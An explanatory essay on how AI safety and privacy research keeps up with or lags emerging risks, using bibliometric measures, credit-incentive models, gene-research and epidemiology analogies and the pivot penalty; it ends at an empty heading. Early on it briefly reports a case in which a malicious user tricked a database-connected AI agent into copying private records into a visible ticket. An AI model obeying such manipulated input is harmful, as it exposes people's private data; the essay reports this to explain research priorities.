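# How AI safety research follows or misses emerging risks

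## What does it mean for research to follow or miss a risk?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. AI privacy research, a related field, studies how these systems expose information about people. Both fields now focus much of their effort on language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a language model was something to chat with. By 2025 companies were also selling agents, which plan and use tools to take actions such as browsing, running code or sending messages. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, give ChatGPT Agent, Manus, Cursor and Claude Code as examples.

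An agent can do damage that a chatbot can't. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which a malicious user tricked an agent with broad access to a company's database into copying private records to a ticket, where the user could see them.

Judging whether research kept up with a risk takes a measure of attention, a date for the risk and a standard for how much attention the risk deserved. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and put only 2.0% in the group that includes leaks through AI agents. Even a field that responded quickly would have had a low share, because the figure pools ten years and for most of them nobody could buy such an agent.

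### Attention share and lag

Research attention is the effort a field gives to a topic. Nobody can observe that effort directly, so bibliometrics (the measurement of research through counts of papers, citations, authors and topics) uses published papers as a stand-in. *The Link Between Standardization and Economic Growth* (Heikkilä, Ali-Vehmas and Rissanen, 2022) argues that because researchers have limited time, what they publish shows what they thought worth studying. Publications also reflect what researchers had the tools to study, a bias known as the streetlight effect.

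The basic measure is attention share:

attention share = papers on the topic in a period ÷ all papers in the chosen set in that period

Dividing by the total matters because AI conferences have grown so fast that almost every topic has more papers than it used to. But a topic's share can fall even while work on it continues. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal goal-seeking system would behave, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 over that period, so the number on agent foundations went from about six to about eight. Its share fell because almost all the growth was in other topics.

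Lag is the time from when deployment makes a risk real to when research on it reaches a stated level. For a hypothetical household robot, the lag could run from when 10% of households own one to when 1% of papers are about its risks.

| Year | Households with a robot | Papers on its risks | All papers | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 12% | 6 | 1,200 | 0.5% |
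| 3 | 20% | 12 | 1,500 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 31% | 30 | 2,000 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 50 | 2,500 | 2.0% |

Deployment passes its threshold in year 2 and research passes its own in year 4, so the lag is two years. In the same table, lowering the research threshold to 0.5% of papers removes the lag, and raising it to 2% makes the lag three years. Any claim that a field is late therefore depends on the two thresholds chosen, and it's worth checking whether the claim holds with different ones.

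Publication dates can also mislead, because a paper can appear on time and still be about an old system. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 12,668 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper used models 10.45 points behind the best available at the time of testing on an index of model ability, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't say when their tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. In the 746 papers that did give a date, the gap was 3.52 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it is clear that the tested models lagged behind the best available. Counting the papers on a topic would not reveal this lag.

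### Four cases

The lag is negative if research on a risk comes before the risk emerges, near zero if the two come together, and positive if the research comes later. If the research never comes, the lag cannot be computed because the share never reaches the threshold.

AI safety research may have examples of both anticipating a risk and responding as it emerges. Theorists were writing about corrigibility, roughly whether an AI system would let people correct it or shut it down, well before the agent products of 2025. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review whose search for papers ended in November 2023, already includes the topic. Research can anticipate a problem, however, without having a usable answer when it arises. Silva reports that work on attacking chat models and building safeguards for them grew as companies deployed those models.

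Environmental chemistry has a longer record of research lagging behind risks. According to *Advancing the Discovery of Emerging Contaminants*, people noticed wild salmon dying before a 2020 study traced the deaths to a by-product of an antioxidant in tyre rubber. Arizona State University's *Study charts chemicals for potential health concerns* (2023) describes work by Rolf Halden, who tracked 143,000 papers and found that about 14 years typically pass between the first safety concerns about a chemical and the height of concern. Because that period starts with the first concerns rather than the first sale, the lag as defined here would usually be longer.

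Some risks receive very little research, even after an official body calls for it. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency listed thirteen widely produced chemicals as high priorities for study. Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, searched 78 journals for the decade from 2000 to 2009 and found 352 links between articles and those thirteen substances, compared with 9,573 for copper. Five of the thirteen had none. The listing barely helped, as the group averaged about 36 links a year before it and 39 a year after. Triclocarban was an exception, with eight links in the seven years to 2006 and 35 in the next four. Placing a topic in the "never" category is therefore accurate only as of a given date, because research on it may still pick up.

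### When a small share isn't neglect

A low attention share sometimes means that a problem is being neglected. But the problem may also be so hard that researchers work on it and have nothing to publish, or it may already be solved.

A problem may also get little research relative to its harm because the fix is known and cheap. *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* compares the number of papers on five eye conditions with the healthy years of life lost to each. Refractive disorders, such as short sight, made up 45.4% of the burden and 23.2% of the papers, while glaucoma made up 5.2% of the burden and 30.6% of the papers. The smaller share of papers on refractive disorders makes sense because a pair of glasses corrects most refractive error, and people who lack glasses need an optician more than they need further research.

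Research on a risk may also be going on in private. Silva found only one paper on biological risk among 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences, but that count leaves out industry reports. Nearly all the safety frameworks that AI companies publish treat biological weapons as a central danger. Researchers also have an obvious reason not to publish instructions for making such weapons. Arb Research, which compiles a yearly review of technical safety work from public information, acknowledges that it captures mostly "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that can already be written up as a paper.

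### Three yardsticks

Whether research has missed a risk depends on what the research is compared with. Later sections use three yardsticks. Deployment is how widely people use a technology. Recorded harm is damage that has been documented, for instance in an incident database (a public collection of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm). Expert judgement of severity is what informed people think could go wrong and how badly.

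Medicine has the best-developed way of comparing research with harm, because epidemiologists can measure very different illnesses in one unit, the years of healthy life lost. *Global distribution of research efforts* compares each disease's share of publications from 1999 to 2021 with its share of that burden. Cancers got more research than their burden would suggest, and heart disease and respiratory infections got less. An earlier analysis, *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, found that the global burden of disease accounted for none of the distribution of health research in the following year. AI has no such unit for adding up harms as different as a leaked database, a biased hiring tool and help with a cyberattack.

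The yardsticks can also point in opposite directions. Grandjean and colleagues concede that people are still exposed to lead and other familiar pollutants, which is a reason to go on studying them; the regulators' list pointed to chemicals that almost nobody had examined. In AI the same split is a live quarrel. Silva starts from documented harms to Black people, such as a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and argues that a field calling itself "safety" should count them. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, whom Silva quotes as an opponent, has called the prospect of machines much smarter than people a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. No incident database can settle that, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened leaves no entries. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

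 a disagreement about which yardstick ought to win.

### How papers are counted

Older counts relied on searching for keywords and reading the results. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for terms such as "safe", "robust" and "align", added papers they found through influential work, and narrowed the 2,783 candidates to 383 by reading them. Keyword searches return many irrelevant papers. Heikkilä and colleagues searched leading economics journals for "standardization" and found that none of the matching articles was about the subject they meant. Several matched only because they cited a paper with the word in its title.

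Today's counts mostly hand the reading to a language model. The researchers pick a set of venues, write a list of topics with definitions, and have the model assign each paper to a topic from its title and abstract. Silva did this for 69,290 papers, with a quick screening pass and then a closer reading of the 8,374 that survived. A person then checks a sample, and the paper reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which strips out the agreement that luck alone would produce:

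kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By the usual convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Correcting for chance can lower the score sharply. Two models in Silva's study agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a real goal of a paper or just a side note, yet kappa was only 0.46. Most papers passed that test, so two careless readers who nearly always said "yes" would also have agreed most of the time. The formula implies chance agreement of about 72%.

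The meaning of an agreement score depends on whose labels it compares. Silva's kappa measures agreement between two models, and a human checked only the cases where they differed, so any errors that both models made went unseen. Mireshghallah and Li compared their model's labels with a person's and got a kappa of 0.93 for the type of privacy problem. That's excellent agreement, but the sample was only 50 papers, so a category holding 2.0% of the literature would contribute about one.

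Definitions of safety probably matter more than any of this. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition than Silva did. When Silva matched the two datasets, only 27.3% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had called safety fell into Silva's safety class. ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, counts work on bias and explainability as safety but leaves out most privacy-preserving machine learning. It tells readers to treat its totals as estimates.

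Counting papers only at chosen venues misses work published elsewhere. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which covers three large conferences, warns that much safety work appears only in workshops, preprints and blog posts. New topics often appear there first, so such counts will tend to date a topic's arrival too late. For example, the 2026 workshop list of ICLR, one of the three conferences, includes "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond" (the full programme is in ICLR's *Downloads 2026*, 2026), and a count of main-conference papers would miss all of it.

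### The strands of research

Lists of topics age quickly. In 2022 Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, mapped robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Silva's list has nineteen strands. The main ones in safety are:

- Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.
- Alignment training: training models towards people's goals and values, often from human ratings of their answers.
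- Red-teaming: attacking a model on purpose to find out what makes it misbehave.
- Adversarial robustness: keeping a model reliable when someone alters its input to fool it.
- Safeguards: filters and refusals that block harmful requests or answers.
- Scalable oversight: supervising models on work that people can't easily check themselves.
- Monitoring: watching a model in use for signs of trouble.
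- Dangerous-capability evaluations: testing whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- Scheming and deception: studying whether models hide their aims from the people overseeing them.
- Control: limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause it.
- Multi-agent safety: studying what goes wrong when AI systems deal with one another.

Privacy research overlaps with safety at the edges. Its main strands are:

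- Memorization: a model's storing of training text so that someone can draw it out word for word.
- Membership inference: working out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Differential privacy: adding noise during training so that no single record leaves a clear trace.
- Machine unlearning: removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model.
- Federated learning and encrypted computation: training or running models without pooling everyone's raw data.
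- Context leakage: the escape of material a model handles while at work, including through prompt injection, text placed in what an AI system reads that the system then treats as an instruction.
- Attribute inference: deducing someone's age, job or location from ordinary writing or photographs.
- Attribute aggregation: assembling scattered public facts about one person.

Silva's list of nineteen safety strands has no category for a single agent that acts through tools. A paper on a hijacked coding agent might fall under red-teaming or adversarial robustness, alongside papers on chatbots. To find out whether research followed the shift from chatbots to agents, a reader would have to count the agent papers in those categories separately.

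## Why do researchers crowd onto some problems and leave others?

How much attention a topic gets depends on thousands of separate decisions about what to work on next, mostly made by people who have a career to think about. In 2003 Brandon Ogbunu, now an evolutionary biologist at Yale, was choosing a graduate school when a prospective adviser laid out a ten-year plan for him. He would study one family of viruses, move to a related family, and then apply for the grant that starts a laboratory. Ogbunu, who told the story to George Musser for the article *Risky Business* (2026), now thinks the plan was good advice for "a broken incentive system".

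Researchers crowd onto some problems because earlier work on a problem makes further work easier and less risky. They get credit for results they can publish, and existing methods and data reduce the work needed for the next paper. Reviewers come from existing research communities, and busy topics attract newcomers.

### How shared credit sorts people

Suppose ninety researchers each choose between two problems. Problem A has a 10% chance of success and problem B has an 80% chance. Solving either one earns 1 unit of credit, which everyone who chose that problem shares equally:

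expected credit = chance of success × credit for success ÷ number of people who chose the problem

If all ninety start on B, each has an expected share of about 0.009, and the first to switch to A would get all of its expected 0.1. People keep switching until each person's expected share is the same on both problems, which happens with 10 on A (0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01) and 80 on B (0.8 ÷ 80 = 0.01).

Suppose that solving A would avert ten times as much harm as solving B, and that credit were proportional to harm averted. A's expected credit would rise to 0.1 × 10 = 1, while B's would stay at 0.8. The researchers would settle with 50 on A and 40 on B, each expecting 0.02 units of credit. Giving equal credit for both problems therefore keeps 40 more people on B than credit proportional to harm would.

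The example assumes that everyone is equally able, knows the odds and cares only about average credit. It also assumes that switching problems carries no penalty, but papers tend to receive fewer citations the further their authors move from earlier work (the pivot penalty). Each problem's chance of success is also assumed to stay the same however many people work on it, so the eightieth person on B adds nothing. Harm-based credit would lead to the split of 50 and 40, but that isn't necessarily the best split for society.

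Competition does do some good here. The crowd on B thins out the credit, and that is why anyone tries A at all.

### When self-interest spreads people well

In the model that Bergstrom, Foster and Song built in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), extra people do help. Scientists decide whether to leave their everyday work and race to solve a big problem. The first to solve it takes the whole reward, V. Joining costs a fixed amount, F, for learning techniques and equipping a laboratory. Scientists also differ in their "scientific capital", h, which covers ability, money, equipment and contacts. If d is the problem's difficulty, x is the value of the everyday work given up and H is the total capital of everyone in the race, a scientist expects:

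payoff = (V − x × d) × (h ÷ H) − F

In one example, three scholars, Alice, Bob and Carol, have capital of 10, 5 and 4 and could try to decode some ancient symbols. The reward is 20, the difficulty 5, the value of everyday work 1 and the entry cost 4. Once Alice has entered, Bob expects a net gain of 15 × 5/15 − 4 = 1, so he joins. Carol would then expect 15 × 4/19 − 4 = −0.84, so she stays out.

Society benefits from getting the answer sooner, no matter who finds it. The expected wait is d ÷ H, so Bob's arrival cuts it from 0.50 to 0.33, and Carol's would cut it to 0.26. If society bears the same entry costs and values later benefits as much as earlier ones, the model implies that Bob's entry is worthwhile when the solution brings a benefit of more than 24 per unit of time, and Carol's when it brings more than 57.

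When the problem's value to society is between 24 and 57, the right people work on it out of self-interest. Below 24, Bob's effort is wasteful because much of what he stands to gain is credit that Alice would have won anyway. Above 57, which is the worrying case for a neglected risk, too few people work on the problem because the scholars' reward stays at 20 however much everyone else would benefit.

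### Credit for what can be published

Academics can also claim credit for part of an answer. Bergstrom and colleagues imagine two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, studying how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks and geese. Sequencing the genomes earns a reward of 60. Working out the biochemical mechanism earns 30 and costs 6 to begin. Both do the sequencing, but only Daniela, who has more capital, goes on to study the mechanism.

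If they could publish only the complete answer, both would stay to the end, and the expected benefit to society would be 55.28 instead of 51.03. The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the mechanism cost 5 to begin, for example, Elton would stay anyway. But it shows how a field can publish many papers while few people work on the hard part.

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used 6.46 million biomedical chemistry abstracts to measure how often scientists take risks. They treated two chemicals as linked if both appeared in the same abstract. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated ones already in the literature, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed, even though the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

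Riskier papers received more citations in their first three years. Foster and colleagues calculated how often a risky project would have to succeed, compared with a safe one, to receive as many citations on average.

| Kind of project | Mean citations | Success rate needed, relative to a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.38 | 100% |
| At least one new link | 11.00 | 76% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

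They doubt that risky projects succeed that often, and if they are right, playing safe is the better strategy. This is a judgement, because their data does not include projects that never led to a paper. Two chemicals can also appear in the same abstract without having much to do with each other.

Some scientists take risks anyway, perhaps because the hope of fame makes up for the poor average return. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had introduced new chemicals, and new links within a subfield, more often than their peers. Desperation might also lead scientists to gamble. Carl Bergstrom told Musser that he used to advise students to be cautious, until one replied that the job market was so bad that gambling made sense.

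### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect means searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp, though he dropped them elsewhere, because the light is better there. In research, it is easier to look where methods, data and measures already exist. Bergstrom and colleagues expect a problem to quickly become easier to start working on once someone has found the way forward and the tools have become standard.

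Human genes are a good place to look for the effect because biologists have a nearly complete list of what they could study. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features for each of 12,948 genes and trained a model to predict how many papers had been published on each gene. The model's ranking of the genes correlated with the actual ranking at 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match.

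Just fifteen features gave almost the same accuracy. They include the length of the gene and how much of its RNA and protein the body's tissues contain. Biologists suspected that these properties make a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods.

Importance probably explains only part of why researchers study some genes more than others. The most studied genes were three to five times more likely than others to show genetic signs of importance, but researchers gave them about 13 times as much attention as the least studied genes.

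Genes that were studied early also drew more research later. The 16% of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, while 27% of genes had never had a full paper of their own. Even US grants meant for exploratory or innovative work led to papers with much the same imbalance.

Newer experiments can test nearly every gene at once, which should have spread attention across more genes. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the stage at which understudied genes drop out of research. In 148 studies of gene activity, researchers had detected changes in 18,295 genes but named only 161 of them in their titles and abstracts. An abstract has room for only a few genes, but the 161 that researchers named were far better studied than the rest.

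Richardson and colleagues also tested 45 factors that might explain which genes researchers highlight. One of the best predictors was whether a public catalogue stocked a plasmid (a ready-made loop of DNA that laboratories use in experiments) for the gene. The availability of plasmids may result from attention as much as cause it, since laboratories make them for the genes they already study.

Fear of being ignored doesn't seem to be a good reason to avoid obscure genes. Since 2001, papers about less popular genes have tended to receive more citations than papers about popular ones. But this average, too, covers only projects that ended in a paper.

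A convenient measure can narrow a field, just as a convenient tool can. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn of the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and come to treat everything else as unimportant. In one of their examples, a search for solid battery materials can aim for those that conduct ions well and neglect whether anyone could manufacture or recycle them.

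### Reviewers and busy topics

Journals and conferences mostly recruit reviewers who have already published in the area. Those reviewers know the established questions best, and a topic that falls between fields may have few people qualified to judge it. Bisht and colleagues argue that publishing favours ideas that fit the prevailing theory. They point to Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern in a crystal that was impossible under the accepted rules. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 29 years after the discovery.

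One famous case can't show how common this is. Peers may also favour safe work without being hostile to new ideas. Musser points out that even forgiving colleagues prefer an actual paper to a story about a risky project that failed.

Topics that are already large attract more new papers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics*, estimated the strength of the pull in four disciplines with a simple rule:

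new papers on a topic ∝ (existing papers on the topic)^α

If α is 0, a topic's size has no effect on how many new papers it attracts. If α is 1, a topic with ten times as many existing papers attracts ten times as many new ones. The last column below uses the estimates for ordinary journals to show how many times as many new papers the larger topic would attract.

| Discipline | α, top journals | α, other journals | New papers if a topic is ten times larger (other journals) |
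|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.92 | 8.3 times as many |
| Physics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 5.4 times as many |
| Economics | 0.52 | 0.64 | 4.4 times as many |
| Biomedicine | 0.33 | 0.45 | 2.8 times as many |

Every value is between 0 and 1, so large topics attract more new attention than small ones but grow more slowly in proportion to their size. This is a milder process than "the rich get richer" suggests.

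The pull was weaker in top journals in all four disciplines. That counts somewhat against the idea that the most selective reviewers insist on crowded topics, although the researchers who submit to those journals may also differ. Li and colleagues also concede that large topics may be large because they are valuable. Nobody has an objective measure of scientific value that could test this.

### Does research follow disease?

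Counts of healthy years lost also make it possible to check whether research follows need over time. *Global distribution of research efforts* found that the gap between research and the burden of disease halved between 1999 and 2019 because the burden shifted toward diseases that were already well studied. When the team repeated the calculation with each disease's share of research frozen at its 1999 level, the gap narrowed just as fast. When they froze the burden of disease instead, it didn't narrow at all.

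The gap shrank because the burden of infectious disease fell, while the research barely changed. Allowing up to ten years for researchers to react did not change this result.

COVID-19 was the main exception. The category that includes it, respiratory infections and tuberculosis, rose from 3% of disease research in 2019 to 12–14% in 2020 and 2021. Researchers can evidently change direction within a year when a danger is obvious to everyone.

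Researchers who turn to a new danger may still study familiar questions. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, an early study of the pandemic literature, found that researchers were passing over genes that large experiments had linked to the disease, unless those genes were already popular. It was too soon to tell how much the neglected genes mattered or whether follow-up work was coming.

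Where researchers live also affects what they study. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* found that for every 10 million healthy years of life a country lost to a disease, its researchers published 73.9% more papers on that disease. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 17% to 131%. The study found no such link worldwide.

Both findings can be true because of where the research is done. High-income countries produce close to 80% of the publications and bear 10% of the disease burden, according to *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*. Researchers in each country can therefore respond to local needs and still collectively miss most of the world's illness.

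### AI tools and the range of questions

AI tools work best where data is plentiful, so they could strengthen the streetlight effect. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for signs of this in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI and counted 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop the AI methods.

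To measure how broad a range of topics the papers covered, the researchers turned each title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space where similar papers sit close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that fewer of them built on each other's work.

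Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. Hao and colleagues tested several explanations for why AI use clustered in certain topics. The availability of data seemed to be a major factor, while funding priorities and the topics' earlier impact explained almost none of the clustering.

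The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a drop in the number of topics that science as a whole covers. AI papers are too small a share of the total to have had such an effect. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Scientists in data-rich areas may be more likely to take up AI because it is more useful to them.

However, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied three large preprint collections and found that scientists who used language models drew on more diverse earlier work.

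Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, examined AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In July 2021, biologists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. There has not yet been a similar rise in early drug development.

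AlphaFold2 supplied information about proteins that had little data before, and researchers moved to the proteins that had become easier to study. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that AI work concentrates where data is available. An AI tool may narrow research when it only analyses existing data and broaden it when it produces data on something new.

### The case for crowding

Researchers who concentrate on the same problem can check each other's results and build on them. Hao and colleagues accept that a narrower focus may help replication and bring practical solutions sooner, and Foster and colleagues defend the routine work of understanding a known relationship more deeply.

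Tractability is also a good reason to choose a problem, since work on a question nobody can answer averts no harm. In the example of the ninety researchers, A was worth ten times as much as B but had only a 10% chance of success. A's expected benefit exceeds B's only if that chance is above 8%. Someone who put it at 5% could reasonably defend the crowd's choice of B, and few people could confidently say which figure was right for a new kind of risk.

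Work on easier problems can also make harder ones tractable. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had already worked out, and its predictions then helped researchers study proteins whose structures no one had worked out.

A problem can stay neglected even after it becomes tractable. Stoeger and colleagues found that 83% of the human genes that had never had a full paper of their own already had data that could guide an experiment. They estimated that, at the existing pace, biologists would need at least 50 more years to study every gene sufficiently.

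## What does it cost a researcher to change topic?

A tractable problem can stay neglected because the people who could work on it are busy with other problems and switching has a high cost. In Bergstrom and colleagues' model, taking up a big problem has a fixed entry cost. In practice, the cost seems to depend on how far a researcher has to move. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), found that the further a paper departs from its authors' recent work, the less likely it is to become highly cited.

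### Measuring a pivot

To measure how far someone has moved, Hill and colleagues compare the journals cited in a new paper with the journals the same person cited over the previous three years. Each set of references becomes a list of numbers, with one entry for each of 40,225 journals. Then:

pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no journal in common. Suppose a researcher's past work cites journals A and B equally, and the new paper cites B and C equally. Counting journals in the order A, B, C, the lists are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1):

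cosine similarity = (1×0 + 1×1 + 0×1) ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The pivot size is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For a paper with several authors, the study averages their pivots.

Three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020 give a feel for the scale.

| Pivot size | Earlier work | COVID-19 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | A related coronavirus in camels, and viruses from bats | Isolating the new virus |
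| 0.51 | Vaccines and immune responses for HIV and influenza | A candidate vaccine |
| 0.95 | Mathematical models of crime, and spreading processes on networks | Forecasting the epidemic |

The last researcher probably had more relevant skills than 0.95 suggests, since the mathematics of spreading carries over from one subject to another. Cited journals show which literature someone draws on, which isn't quite the same as what they know how to do.

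Mid-range pivot scores are also common, because there are so many journals that even a researcher who never changes subject will cite a somewhat different mix each time. When Hill and colleagues grouped the references into 154 broad fields rather than by journal, only 5% of papers had a pivot above 0.5.

### The size of the penalty

The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015. A paper counts as highly cited if it is in the top 5% for its field and year, so the average rate is 5%. The rate was 7.4% among papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% among those with the largest.

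The same pattern appears in more ordinary papers. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and papers with the largest pivots received about 55% fewer.

Preprints, which researchers post before a journal accepts them, include some projects that never become published papers. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints released from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were later published, while those with the largest were published 35% less often. If that gap also held for the older papers, the 2.2% chance of a highly cited paper would drop to about 1.4%, counting unpublished papers too. This still leaves out projects that were abandoned before anyone wrote them up.

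The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in 88.2% of them it grew steeper between 1970 and 2019.

### Is it the move or the person?

Researchers who make large pivots may differ from those who don't. They might have fewer resources, or be leaving a topic because it was going badly. To deal with this, Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers from 2005 to 2010 with that researcher's other papers from the same period. They estimated how much the chance of a highly cited paper falls between a pivot of 0 and a pivot of 1.

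| Papers compared | Fall in the chance of a highly cited paper |
|---|---|
| All papers in the sample | 7.5 percentage points |
| Papers by the same researcher | 4.1 points |
| Papers by the same researcher in the same journal | 3.1 points |

A little under half of the raw penalty reflects differences between researchers who pivot and those who don't. The rest remains when a researcher's large moves are compared with their own small ones.

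Even then, people choose when to move. To study researchers who were pushed to change topic, Hill and colleagues looked at those who had been building on papers that journals later retracted. They excluded the researchers who wrote the retracted papers themselves. The comparison group had cited other papers from the same journals and years. After a retraction, researchers who had cited the paper more than once made larger pivots, by 0.037, and their chance of writing a highly cited paper fell by 0.7 percentage points.

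This is good evidence that a shock to a line of research hurts the people working on it, but weaker evidence about the harm from pivoting itself. Dividing one number by the other implies a fall of about 19 points for a full pivot, nearly five times the estimate from comparing a researcher's own papers. Unplanned moves may do more harm than planned ones, but a retraction may also damage the standing of related work, including work by people who don't change topic.

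A smaller test in psychology has the same problem. It used a project that tried to replicate 100 studies and failed with 64. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited those 64 studies made slightly larger pivots afterwards and had fewer highly cited papers. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a full pivot lowers the chance of a highly cited paper by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, and pivoting probably wasn't the only thing that hurt these researchers.

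### Reputation and expertise

Researchers who change topic may lose an audience, because people in the new area don't know their name and might overlook a good paper. This probably doesn't explain the whole penalty, which shrank by only 26%, from 4.1 points to 3.1, among papers in the same journal. Those papers reach roughly the same readers, so the penalty should have mostly disappeared if a lost audience were the only cause. The test isn't perfect, because a large journal has many audiences and reputation helps researchers get into good journals.

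The penalty also applies to early-career researchers, who have less reputation to lose. Among researchers who had each published five papers in the previous three years, the penalty for a full pivot was 5.0 points for those one to three years into their careers and 3.1 points for those with ten years or more. The margins of error are too wide to say that the penalty is larger for early-career researchers.

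Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for PhD places at one large American university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. After allowing for grades and other differences, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. That is about as much as a drop of 0.06 in an undergraduate grade average on a four-point scale. Those who changed subject and got in took longer to graduate, but they published about as much as other students and were cited about as often.

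These applicants had hardly begun to build a reputation, so something else must put them at a disadvantage. The obvious explanation is that they lack training. A lack of expertise would also fit Hill and colleagues' finding that high-pivot papers tend to cite journals that are rarely cited together, and have less of the conventional grounding that highly cited papers usually have. The unusual combinations aren't enough to explain the penalty, though, since it barely changed when the researchers compared papers with similar levels of novelty and convention.

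Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report an outside evaluator's doubts about an earlier version of the study. The evaluator wondered whether the rewards of pivoting simply arrive later, whether journals' preferences had changed, and whether fields would be a better yardstick than journals. The published version has fair answers on timing and on fields. The penalty looks similar whether one counts citations over two, five or ten years, and it survives when fields replace journals. The evaluator also thought the benefits of pivoting under-explored, and that objection still seems right to me̶

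The number of citations to a paper is a reasonable measure of what its author gains or loses, but it doesn't capture well how much a new field benefits when someone brings it a useful method.

### COVID-19 as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusually strong reason to change topic in 2020. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from that year. The median pivot for these papers was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers, which means that many researchers moved far from their earlier work to study COVID-19.

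Citations had not had time to build up, so the study rated each paper by its journal, using the share of that journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that became highly cited. By this measure, COVID-19 papers did better than others overall. The penalty still appeared among COVID-19 papers, since those by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work tended to be in weaker journals.

An urgent topic can therefore offer a bonus that offsets some of what a researcher loses by moving to it. It is hard to say how much of the bonus came from the topic. In about four-fifths of fields, researchers who published on COVID-19 were more experienced and had stronger citation records than their colleagues. Editors were also eager for papers on the pandemic, and a measure based on journals can't separate their eagerness from the quality of the work.

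The penalty was also less consistent than usual. Among COVID-19 papers, larger pivots were associated with weaker journals in 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% among other papers from 2020. Some of those fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference may be noise.

Researchers who switched to COVID-19 seem to have sought help. COVID-19 papers had about 1.5 more authors than was typical for their field, and an unusual number of those authors had never worked together before. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with better results, but the penalty for changing topic appeared with or without them. COVID-19 papers were less likely to acknowledge a grant, whatever the size of the pivot, which suggests that many researchers changed topic before they received funding for it.

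### Does this carry over to AI safety?

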